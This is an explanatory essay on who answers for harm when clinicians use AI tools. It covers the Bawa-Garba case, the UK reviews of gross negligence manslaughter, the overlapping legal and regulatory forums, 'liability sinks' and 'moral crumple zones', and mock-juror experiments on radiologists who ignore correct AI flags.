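In June 2017 a disciplinary tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba for 12 months. It took the hospital's failings into account and found that she had corrected the weaknesses in her clinical skills. It thought she was no more likely to make such mistakes in future than any other reasonably competent doctor.

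The GMC appealed because it wanted Bawa-Garba struck off, and in January 2018 the High Court replaced the tribunal's sanction with removal from the register. In *General Medical Council v Bawa-Garba* (Ouseley, 2018), the court held that the tribunal had failed to respect the jury's verdict by treating the hospital's problems as a reason for leniency.

Many doctors were furious. *Tragedy heaped upon tragedy* (Taylor and Reynolds) describes a historic vote of no confidence in the GMC. New Law Journal (2018) reports that thousands of doctors supported Bawa-Garba because they thought her treatment would discourage others from being honest about mistakes. Jack's parents opposed her return to medicine. The courts therefore had no single public opinion to follow, even though maintaining public confidence is one of the purposes of medical discipline.

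In August 2018 the Court of Appeal unanimously restored the suspension. Lord Burnett and his fellow judges accepted that the conviction was conclusive, but held that the jury and the tribunal were "addressing different questions and at different times". The jury had decided whether her past conduct was a crime, while the tribunal had to decide what would protect the public in future, and could consider the hospital's failings just as the judge had when sentencing her. The court's media summary, *Bawa-Garba (Appellant) v General Medical Council (Respondent)* (2018), adds that serious harm does not create a presumption that a doctor should be struck off.

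The Court of Appeal had the better argument. The High Court was right that a tribunal can't retry a criminal case, but the jury didn't have to decide how much the hospital had contributed, so the tribunal could learn little about that from the verdict. If the tribunal had ignored the hospital's failings too, it would have decided her future without considering much of what had happened that day.

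When sentencing Bawa-Garba, the trial judge had assumed that her medical career was over. The appeal judges said it would have been quite wrong for the tribunal to act on that assumption. If tribunals did so, a doctor could lose their career because each forum thought another had already decided the question. In 2019 a tribunal allowed Bawa-Garba to return to work under supervision.

In a prosecution involving an AI tool, jurors could likewise concentrate on what the radiologist did after the flag and hear little about months of false alarms. A later tribunal could give those alarms more weight.

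### The reviews that followed

The government asked the surgeon Norman Williams to examine how such cases affected patient safety. His report, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018), found that convictions were rare. Since 1994, prosecutors had charged 47 health professionals over the deaths of 38 patients. Juries convicted 23, and appeal courts later overturned four of the convictions. But Williams found that fear of prosecution was making doctors less open about mistakes.

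Part of this fear concerned the notes that doctors write to reflect on their own work. Many believed that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's notes to convict her, although the Medical Protection Society, which supported her defence, said the jury hadn't seen them. Williams recommended that the GMC lose its power to demand such notes. The government's 2026 draft would make this change, while letting doctors submit their notes voluntarily.

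Capsticks' *Williams rapid policy review into gross negligence manslaughter makes 10 recommendations* (2018) points out that Williams recommended no similar protection for negligence claims. If the radiologist wrote "I had stopped trusting the flags", the GMC couldn't demand the note, but the patient's lawyers could still ask a court for it.

Williams also wanted to remove the GMC's right to appeal against tribunal decisions, which it had used against Bawa-Garba. The government of the day accepted this but never changed the law. In March 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care proposed keeping the right, because the GMC has appealed decisions about only 60 doctors since 2016 and usually wins. On 3 December it published a revised draft and reopened the question of how to oversee disciplinary decisions. The department's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative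 framework* (2026) runs until 11 February 2027.

The GMC commissioned a separate review, chaired by Leslie Hamilton. In June 2019, the review made 29 recommendations intended to make medical regulation support a fairer culture (NHFT Libraries Daily Health News, *Review on gross negligence manslaughter and culpable homicide*, 2019).

### When forums reach different conclusions

Two forums can disagree about the same conduct without either making a mistake. The table gives examples from medical AI.

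| Mismatch | Example | Why the conclusions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Liable but blameless | A hospital trains its staff well and has a sound procedure for disputed scans. A radiologist ignores the procedure and misses a bleed that the AI flagged. The hospital pays. | An employer is liable for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong |
| Blameworthy but not liable | A radiologist dismisses a correct flag without opening the scan, but the patient would probably have suffered the same brain damage anyway. | The patient can't prove that the carelessness caused the injury |
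| Professional misconduct without harm | A doctor records that they checked dozens of AI-written summaries but never read them. By luck, all the summaries were accurate. | A regulator can act on dishonesty and risk, whereas a negligence claim requires an injury |
| Political responsibility without personal fault | A new health minister has to explain why public hospitals use a tool that misses bleeds in older patients. A predecessor approved the purchase. | Ministers answer for their departments, including decisions made before they arrived |

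Some of these mismatches are deliberate. Making employers pay gives patients a defendant with money, and making ministers answer for their predecessors means parliament always has somebody to question. The mismatch in the radiologist's case is harder to defend from the patient's point of view, because the GMC could discipline the radiologist but the patient would receive nothing for the brain damage.

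### The CT case in every forum

The table follows the CT case through the English forums in a plausible order, assuming it happened in an NHS hospital. In practice, several of the proceedings could overlap.

| Forum | Main question | Evidence it would need | What it could impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient and family | What happened, and is anyone sorry? | An honest account from staff, including the flag | Loss of trust; a refusal to forgive |
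| Hospital safety review | Why did a correct warning not prevent the injury? | AI and image-viewing logs, staffing levels, earlier disagreements with the tool | New procedures or training; withdrawal of the tool from use |
| Device regulator (MHRA) | Are the tool, its display and its instructions safe? | Software version, error rates, reports from other hospitals | Safety warnings; changes to the product; removal from the market |
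| Police and criminal court | Did anyone wilfully neglect the patient? | Proof of whether the radiologist opened the images, and why not | A fine or prison |
| GMC and tribunal | Is the radiologist fit to practise? | Expert opinion, logs, the radiologist's other work, evidence of insight | A warning, restrictions, suspension or removal from the register |
| Civil court | Did negligence cause the brain damage? | Expert opinion, the flag, notes on why the radiologist dismissed it, figures on how such bleeds develop | Compensation |
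| Health ombudsman | Did poor service cause an injustice that the patient can't reasonably take to court? | The hospital's records and its response to the complaint | A recommended apology, payment or change in practice |
| Parliament | Why did public hospitals have no procedure for disagreements? | National error figures, purchasing documents, official advice | Public criticism; a change of policy; pressure on the minister to resign |

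Most of these forums would want the AI tool's log, but they would also need to know when the flag reached the radiologist's screen and which images the radiologist opened afterwards. The record of opened images usually comes from the image viewer, so the hospital has to keep the viewer's log as well as the AI tool's. Even complete logs need interpretation, because a radiologist who looked at the flagged image for 20 seconds may have recognised a harmless calcium deposit or may have been distracted.

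Some forums can get these records more easily than others. The GMC can require a hospital or developer to hand over relevant information and can go to court if either refuses. The patient can ask a court to order disclosure, but needs to know what to ask for. A member of parliament would not normally see an individual patient's records, and would have to rely on the family's account or on national figures.

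A criminal case is unlikely, because an honest misreading is not wilful neglect. If the patient had died, prosecutors could have considered gross negligence manslaughter, but they would have had to prove that the risk of death was serious and obvious from what the radiologist knew at the time. This requirement defeated the prosecution of Honey Rose, an optometrist who failed to examine the inside of a boy's eyes properly and so missed the condition that later killed him. The Department of Health and Social Care summarises the 2017 appeal as holding that a risk isn't obvious if only further investigation would reveal it.

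The flag gave the radiologist a clearer warning than Rose had, but if most flags were false, a jury might not consider the risk obvious. A radiologist who never opened the images might have a better defence on this point than one who saw signs of a bleed and disregarded them, because the first would have known less. The GMC would probably take a much worse view of not looking at all.

### Does satisfying one forum protect someone in another?

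A finding in one forum usually doesn't affect the others. Fitness to Practise News' *Court of Appeal dismisses doctor's appeal in GMC fitness to practise case* (2026) reports on *James v GMC*, in which a doctor was accused of slapping a distressed patient in August 2019. A criminal court convicted the doctor of common assault, but the conviction was overturned on appeal in 2022. A disciplinary tribunal also found that the slap had happened. The High Court quashed that finding because the tribunal had assessed the evidence poorly, and sent the allegation back for another hearing.

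The doctor argued that too much time had passed and that witnesses would have to testify again. On 20 October 2026 the Court of Appeal rejected this argument without deciding whether the allegation was true. A criminal court and a tribunal could both be right to reach different conclusions, because the tribunal requires less proof. The doctor could still be waiting for a final answer more than seven years after the incident.

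The family could accept compensation from the hospital in a settlement and still complain to the GMC about the radiologist. A GMC decision to take no action wouldn't prevent a negligence claim, because a doctor who is fit to practise can still have made one careless mistake.

American developers have more protection in some cases. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims against makers of devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. Most medical AI tools reach the market by an easier route, which mainly requires substantial equivalence to an existing device and generally gives no such protection. Neither route protects a radiologist who uses the tool carelessly.

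Being honest about a mistake can help someone in one forum and hurt them in another. If the radiologist tells the family "I should have looked again", the family gains evidence for a negligence claim. But a professional tribunal may see the admission as evidence of insight, and a false account would turn a clinical mistake into a case about dishonesty. An NHS radiologist has good reason to be candid, because the hospital normally pays the compensation. An American radiologist may find it harder to be candid, because an admission that leads to a settlement could result in a permanent entry in the National Practitioner Data Bank.

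## What happens when duties conflict, or when nobody can be held to account?

The duty to be honest can work against a clinician, and a tool's recommendation, a hospital's policy or a supplier's contract may also conflict with what the clinician thinks is right for the patient.

### When following the AI is legally safer

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that recommends whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin. Suppose NICE has endorsed the system, and the system recommends insulin for a man who lives alone and has begun to forget meals. Insulin without food can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so his doctor would rather keep him on tablets.

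If the doctor prescribes insulin and the man collapses, the doctor can readily point to NICE's endorsement of the tool as a defence. Berz thinks relying on an endorsed tool is reasonable at first sight. If the doctor rejects the recommendation and high blood sugar later damages the man's eyesight, the doctor has to explain why they didn't follow it. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid a lawsuit might therefore prescribe the insulin.

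That defence is weaker than it looks. Berz notes that English law takes account of anything a defendant knew that an ordinary doctor would not. This doctor knew about the missed meals, and the system may not have. The duty to take reasonable care of the patient overrides any expectation that the doctor will follow the tool. Following it is legally safer for the doctor mainly when nobody can prove that they had doubts. A note saying "I disagree with this but have prescribed it" would be very damaging evidence.

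Professional codes agree with the law here, since the GMC expects doctors to use their own judgement. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, and its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* advises staff to document any reasons for following or overriding AI. New Zealand's regulator asks for reasons mainly from doctors who override AI, which gives doctors more incentive to agree with it than the English advice does.

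Berz compares several ways to settle a disagreement. A standard algorithm could decide quickly and consistently but might not account for the patient's circumstances. A second doctor would notice those circumstances but would take longer. Sharing the decision with the patient respects their autonomy, though few patients can judge between a doctor and a machine. The man with diabetes is an exception, because the disagreement is about how he lives. In the CT case the patient can't take part, and a second radiologist is the obvious choice.

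A doctor who follows advice they believe is wrong may win in court, but they have still given a treatment they expected to do harm. They owe the patient an explanation, even if no forum ever asks for one.

### When the hospital requires the tool

Employers can give staff lawful and reasonable instructions, so a hospital can require radiologists to run the CT tool on every head scan. Ordering them to agree with it would conflict with the national guidance in England that Lawton and colleagues cite, which leaves the final decision to a healthcare professional. If a radiologist saw a bleed but reported none because hospital policy was to trust the software, the policy would be no defence to a negligence claim.

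A doctor who sets a tool aside for good reasons is still covered against such a claim. NHS Resolution covers all NHS clinical services, including when staff use AI without approval while treating NHS patients as part of their job. It won't pay to defend criminal charges if someone wilfully departs from the hospital's processes in a way that amounts to gross negligence. The hospital could still discipline a doctor who refuses a reasonable instruction, although English law protects workers from retaliation when they report a danger to patients.

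The GMC tells doctors to raise concerns about unsafe systems. This duty matters more than the freedom to ignore such a system, because a radiologist who ignores a bad tool without reporting it protects their own patients but leaves their colleagues' patients at risk.

Sometimes an individual has nothing to disregard, as when software sorts the reading queue and delays a scan that nobody has opened. Berz warns that such tools can't absolve clinicians of responsibility for what the software misses. Holding a radiologist responsible is fair if they opened the scan and overlooked a bleed, but unfair if the delay caused the harm. Even then, radiologists who had noticed the problem and told nobody would bear some moral responsibility.

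### When openness meets legal advice and confidentiality clauses

After the injury in the CT case, the hospital's lawyers might advise staff to say as little as possible, and the developer's contract might forbid the hospital to reveal how the tool performs. The NHS trust's statutory duty of candour still requires it to tell the family about the flag. A trust can't use a contract to escape a duty that Parliament has imposed, and confidentiality clauses usually make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. Legal privilege lets the trust withhold its lawyers' advice, but not the underlying facts.

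Confidentiality causes more trouble when the family asks why the radiologist ignored the software. Suppose the developer has told the hospital, in confidence, that the latest version raises twice as many false alarms as the previous one. This might help explain the radiologist's decision, but the hospital could argue that it is a fact about the product, not about what happened to this patient, and the duty of candour may not cover it. If the family sued, a court could order the hospital to disclose the figures. Berz mentions a right under data protection law to meaningful information about automated decisions, but it would probably not help here, because a radiologist made the decision.

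The GMC requires individual doctors to be honest when something goes wrong, and a hospital lawyer's advice doesn't cancel that duty. But a doctor may not know the AI tool's performance figures, or may risk a claim for breach of confidence by revealing them. The doctor may then have to give the family a true account while knowing it is incomplete. Hospitals could prevent much of this by insisting, when they buy a tool, on a contract term that lets them share its performance data with injured patients and safety investigators.

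### Too many demands

Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, argues that conflicting expectations can make an organisation less effective, and calls this "multiple accountabilities disorder". He distinguishes five meanings of accountability: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. For a hospital with the CT tool, these might mean, respectively, publishing error rates, facing penalties for failures, doing what the health minister orders, obeying the law and professional codes, and meeting patients' needs. His case study is ICANN, which administers the internet's domain names. Its leaders struggled in its first four years because their critics wanted different kinds of accountability.

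Romzek and Dubnick had already described a deadlier example. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could stop their rubber seals from working, and had advised a delay. NASA managers challenged this advice, Thiokol's managers overruled it, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection.

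A presidential commission concentrated on the technical and managerial causes of the Challenger accident, which Romzek and Dubnick considered too narrow. They argue that NASA's strength had been professional accountability, which relied on its experts' standards, but that political and bureaucratic demands distracted the agency from it. Those demands were legitimate, since politicians had paid for a shuttle that would fly often and a large agency needs a chain of command. Romzek and Dubnick also thought the reforms after the accident were as likely to worsen NASA's problems as to improve its performance, because they moved the agency still further from the professional approach of the 1960s.

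One accident can't show that professional accountability is safe on its own. A launch-pad fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, during the period that Romzek and Dubnick preferred. But pressures like those they describe could easily arise in a hospital. The tool in the earlier example raises 86 false alarms in 1,000 scans. Writing a two-minute note about each would take radiologists nearly three hours. If the hospital, its insurer, an auditor and the device regulator each wanted a separate two-minute form, the paperwork would take more than eleven hours, and the radiologists would have less time to look at scans.

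### The case for overlapping forums

Thomas Schillemans and Mark Bovens reply that overlapping forums also provide redundancy, because one forum can catch what another misses. The welfare scandals support this argument. In Australia the courts succeeded where the Ombudsman had failed, and in the Netherlands an ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament helped families whom the courts had failed.

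Forums can back each other up only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose three forums each have a 30 percent chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is less than 3 percent. But if they all depend on a log that the hospital has deleted, they will all miss the fault. A forum that gets it wrong can also undermine the others, as the Ombudsman did with its first Robodebt report.

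Overload is the greater danger before a decision, when several bodies tell the same busy person to do incompatible things. Redundancy helps most afterwards, when forums with different powers examine what happened. A hospital can reduce overload without losing the benefit of redundancy by keeping one record that every forum accepts, as long as the developer or someone else holds a separate copy.

### When every forum stops short

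Novelli and colleagues warn that poor handling of many hands and many eyes can produce either a surplus of accountability or a gap in which nobody is accountable. A gap doesn't require a cover-up. Suppose an update makes the CT tool worse at finding bleeds in very old patients. It misses a faint one, a careful radiologist misses it too, and t-PA injures the patient. Each forum could have a sound reason to stop:

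- A civil court may find that the radiologist took reasonable care. Clyde & Co expects defendants to argue this when a clinician reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, and the claim against the clinician then fails.
- A claim against the developer may fail because standalone software might not count as a product, and the patient can't prove that the developer should have foreseen the error.
- The GMC may find nothing wrong with the radiologist's fitness to practise, and it can't discipline the hospital or the developer.
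- The device regulator may conclude that one missed bleed is within the tool's expected error rate.
- The health ombudsman may say that the patient could reasonably go to court.
- The health minister may tell parliament that no national figures exist.

Most of these answers are reasonable on their own. A careful radiologist, for example, shouldn't lose their licence. But nobody has found out why the update made the tool worse, or why the hospital didn't notice. The patient's best chance of compensation is probably through the hospital's non-delegable duty.

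Judges can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Berz doubts that this will often work for AI, because even well-tested systems make errors and several parties share control of them. Evidence that the tool had repeatedly missed similar bleeds would help more, because it would suggest that the injury resulted from a fault someone should have found.

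One patient can't collect that evidence. Collecting it depends on hospitals reporting problems to the device regulator and recording which version of a tool they used, both of which NHS Resolution recommends. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents to the national commission's call for evidence disagreed that current rules are sufficient to ensure safety.

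Nguyen and colleagues argue that some combinations of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible. They borrow Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for a structure, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, that absorbs blame, leaving no identifiable person to answer for a decision. They add that some organisations benefit from this and present AI as objective to shield themselves.

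They accept that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. In the example of the faulty update, the hospital could make one manager responsible for testing each new version. That wouldn't guarantee compensation for the patient, but it would give every forum somebody to question.

### Moral crumple zones

When a forum does blame someone, it may blame whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. But while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of a human operator who had only limited control over it.

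One of her main examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that helped cool the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

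Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that focusing on them hid the choices of managers, designers and regulators.

She also discusses an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Federal investigators later found that the driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its test drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Someone in a moral crumple zone can therefore be at fault, and the unfairness may be that everyone else involved faces so few consequences.

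Elish chose well-known accidents, which can show that front-line staff sometimes take too much of the blame but not how often they do.

### Liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues make a similar argument about the law. They fear that clinicians will become "liability sinks", drawing liability away from AI as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Usually, the software makes a recommendation and a clinician accepts or overrides it. The clinician can be legally accountable for the result, even if they had no way of knowing about a flaw in the software, such as the diabetes system's lower accuracy for some ethnic groups.

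Patients have practical reasons to bring claims against the clinician rather than the developer. Proving that software is defective requires expensive experts. British product liability law also assesses a product as it was when supplied, so later updates may not count. It gives producers a defence based on the state of knowledge at the time. Showing that a doctor was careless is usually easier, and the doctor's employer can afford to pay. NHS Resolution considers claims against NHS organisations far more likely than claims against developers.

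When an employer pays the damages, the clinician still bears part of the burden. Lawton and colleagues point out that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee was at fault, so the clinician has a finding of negligence against them. Clinicians involved in an injury can also become "second victims" who suffer depression, anxiety or worse. Many cope partly by learning from what went wrong, which is difficult if nobody can explain what the software did.

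*Accidental injustice* (2024) goes further and says courts would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects. This conflicts with Clyde & Co's expectation that a claim will fail if the clinician relied on the tool reasonably. Which is right will depend on how much checking the courts demand. Clinicians will become liability sinks if judges expect them to catch almost every error, but if judges expect very little, some patients will have nobody to sue.

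English law may have become somewhat more favourable to clinicians since Lawton and colleagues wrote, because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has applied hospitals' non-delegable duty to AI. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce also thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more a system can do without people. Clinicians are probably most exposed when a tool is officially advisory but they have no time to question it.

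Doctors' representatives are still worried. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* describes a Medical Protection Society report, which warns that clinicians risk absorbing all the legal responsibility for defective AI. The society defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in who is held liable. So does Lawton, a doctor who leads on AI at an NHS trust and whose declaration of interests describes him as "a potential liability sink".

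### The last person able to protect the patient

The main argument for concentrating accountability on clinicians is that they are often the last people who can stop an error. Developers never meet the patient, and managers don't read the scan. If clinicians were not accountable, they would have less reason to check for errors. Nazem (2026), in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, an article for a medical defence union, accepts that accountability for an AI-drafted discharge summary rests with the clinician whose name is on it.

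This argument works when the clinician has the time, information and authority to stop the error. Lawton and colleagues give an example from driving where the person in charge lacked the time. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, so the driver was the last person in charge but could do almost nothing.

A radiologist with the images open and several minutes to study them is in a much better position. Lawton and colleagues also say that most current radiology tools resemble a design they prefer, in which software highlights areas and possible diagnoses for the clinician to consider. The CT case is therefore a poor example of a liability sink, and a better one would be a doctor who has to approve an opaque recommendation every minute.

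Being last also doesn't reduce what anybody else has to justify. If the hospital gave radiologists too little time to read each scan, it should explain why, even if this radiologist was careless.

### What clinicians say

For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviewees supported AI as an aid to their own judgement, particularly for screening and flagging risks, but worried about answers that sound confident but are wrong. Their trust depended partly on local testing, their institution's endorsement and clear accountability. Abu Assab and colleagues conclude that hospitals need policies on how staff should use, document, challenge or override AI.

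Participants needed only some awareness of digital tools, so some may have been imagining AI they had never used. The interviews can show what clinicians worry about, but not how common each worry is.

Nazem reports a survey of 1,175 UK doctors by the same defence union. Nearly half thought digital care could improve their daily practice. Among those who thought it could make their practice worse, 74 percent were concerned about inaccurate AI advice and 77 percent about extra work from follow-up queries. Nazem takes this to mean that doctors fear having to check and correct the software on top of their existing work.

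The people who build AI may think about accountability much less. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from technical, legal and other backgrounds, and found that some had little awareness of or contact with accountability standards, a problem the academic literature had missed.

Uncertainty could also stop clinicians from using good tools. Lawton and colleagues predict that many will turn the machine off. Members of the National AI Commission agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adopting AI in health care, according to the minutes of their second meeting.

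### Investigations that don't assign blame

People who expect blame have a reason to stay quiet, so some investigators promise not to assign it. England's national patient safety investigators can compel staff to answer questions, but they are not allowed to decide whether anyone is legally liable or should face discipline. Air accident investigators work similarly. In the United States, for example, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a claim for damages.

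The English investigators at HSSIB recently opened an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals, according to their interim chief executive in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). This AI software listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Suppose a doctor stopped reading the drafts after a month because managers had filled the time saved with extra patients. Telling the investigators this could lead to safer rules in every hospital, but the doctor might stay silent if the GMC could use the admission against them.

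This protection makes it harder for a patient injured by an error in one of those notes to prove negligence. The admission would be excellent evidence, but the patient would normally need a High Court order to obtain it. The hospital's own records remain available, including any drafts and logs it has kept, but they may not show that the doctor had stopped reading. The investigators' published report may explain why such errors happen without helping the patient prove what happened in their own case.

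The protection is easiest to justify when an investigation could prevent many injuries and the witness would otherwise have said nothing. But national investigations cover few subjects, so the family in the CT case would probably have to rely on the hospital's own review. Staff may speak less freely in that review because it lacks the same protection.

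## Whom do people blame, and does expecting blame change how AI is used?

Staff who keep quiet in a hospital review are guessing how other people will judge them. Few real cases exist to guide them, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Other experiments test whether decision-makers check a machine's advice more carefully when they expect to have to explain their decision.

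### Mock jurors and the CT case

The CT case comes from a series of experiments led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University. In the first, which appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025, 652 people read about a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed a lung cancer. Each person saw one of five versions, chosen at random, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient, as given in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

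| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly when an AI had flagged it than when no AI was used. When the AI had missed it too, they judged the radiologist only slightly less harshly than with no AI, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

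Learning the error rate removed the penalty in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case it made a difference of less than six points, which could be due to chance in groups of roughly 136 people. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI is magic, and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

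They may sympathise too much. If half of a tool's flags are wrong, half are also right, so the patient's lawyer could cite the same figure against the radiologist.

The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected how many participants sided with the patient. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, all 282 participants were told that the AI had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the flag already visible, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) when the radiologist read it once before seeing the flag and again afterward.

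Jurors treated the second radiologist more leniently, even though that radiologist had missed the same bleed twice. AJMC notes that the double-read figure is close to the result without AI in the earlier experiment. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports one interpretation, that a single read looks like passive deference to the machine, but this doesn't fit well because the radiologist overruled the machine in both versions. Jurors may instead have given credit for effort. The experiment also can't separate the effect of reading twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the flag.

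*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) brought these experiments back into the news in November 2026. Its headline figures, 72.9 and 78.7 percent, are the 2025 *NEJM AI* results.

### An older experiment and its replication

Legal scholars once argued that because malpractice law favours standard care, doctors would be afraid to follow AI that recommended something unusual. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 on a representative sample of American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. Depending on the version, the system recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient.

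Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so higher scores in the table mean they found it more reasonable. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and extended it to Germany.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
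|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

People judged doctors more favourably for giving standard care and for agreeing with the AI. They judged a doctor most favourably for accepting the AI's advice to give standard care, and least favourably for rejecting it. In 2020 Americans thought slightly better of a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give five times the usual dose than of one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose.

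The American pattern was the same three years later, but weaker. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the pressure to accept AI's advice would grow as AI became more common. This result doesn't support that prediction, but it isn't strong evidence against it either. The replication excluded about half of its American participants because they failed attention checks or didn't finish, and it took place before today's systems existed.

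The German doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not on juries. The doctors were more lenient than the public overall, but they too gave lower ratings to a doctor who rejected standard advice. They rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the doctors saw little difference between accepting and rejecting unusual advice. But with only 248 doctors, the margin of error allows a gap almost as large as the one for standard advice.

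None of these experiments shows that people object to overruling AI in particular. In both the chemotherapy and CT cases, whenever the doctor rejected the AI's advice, the advice turned out to be right. A radiologist who ignored a colleague's correct warning might be judged just as harshly, but no version of either case included a colleague's warning. Bernstein's "AI penalty" could therefore be a penalty for ignoring any correct warning.

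### Legal fault and moral blame

The mock jurors answered a legal question. The instructions for the second CT experiment said that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that other radiologists ordinarily use. A participant could decide that the radiologist had fallen short of this standard without thinking that the radiologist was a careless person or deserved to suffer for it. Some participants may just have wanted a badly injured patient to receive compensation.

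Shannon (2026), in *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring moral blame. Participants had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a large language model. When an AI disagreed with the doctor, they thought the doctor was lazier and less certain. Calling someone lazy is a judgement of character, and a patient who judges a doctor this way may trust them less even if nothing goes wrong. But people may judge a simulated doctor online differently from a real one they have known for years.

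The CT experiments also provide little evidence of how people divide blame, since participants could only side with the patient or the radiologist and could not blame the hospital or the developer. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, whom Bettelheim quotes, wrote in 2025 that people consistently see doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They think this is because people believe the doctor controls how the technology is used. That belief is partly true in the CT case, since the radiologist made the final decision on the report but could not control how many false alarms the tool raised.

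People who work with AI may blame themselves more, too. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that employees take more responsibility for a bad result when their partner is an AI system than when it is a colleague. Participants imagined assessing loan applications with one or the other and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, starts from the opposite concern, that people who share a task with a machine unconsciously hand some of their responsibility to it. The same person could do both, feeling little responsibility while the software seems to be working and a great deal after it has failed.

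### Why 75 percent isn't a forecast

The percentages don't show how likely a radiologist is to lose a real case. Participants read a short account alone, whereas real jurors hear rival experts and argue with each other. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that expert evidence could change the result, for instance if jurors tend to defer to whichever expert favours AI. Participants in the replication also learned that nobody disputed the cause of the harm, although many real claims fail on that point. In England, judges almost always decide negligence claims without a jury.

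Real jurors might sometimes be harsher. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once lay jurors can see an abnormality that someone has pointed out, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. This is hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how obvious it was beforehand. Showing jurors a scan on which the software has circled the bleed could strengthen this bias.

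The differences between versions are more useful than the percentages, because everything else in the story stayed the same. They can also affect cases that never reach a jury, since lawyers negotiate settlements based on what they think a jury would do. A hospital's lawyer who had read the second CT experiment would have reason to find out whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the flag.

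### How easily do experts follow a wrong machine?

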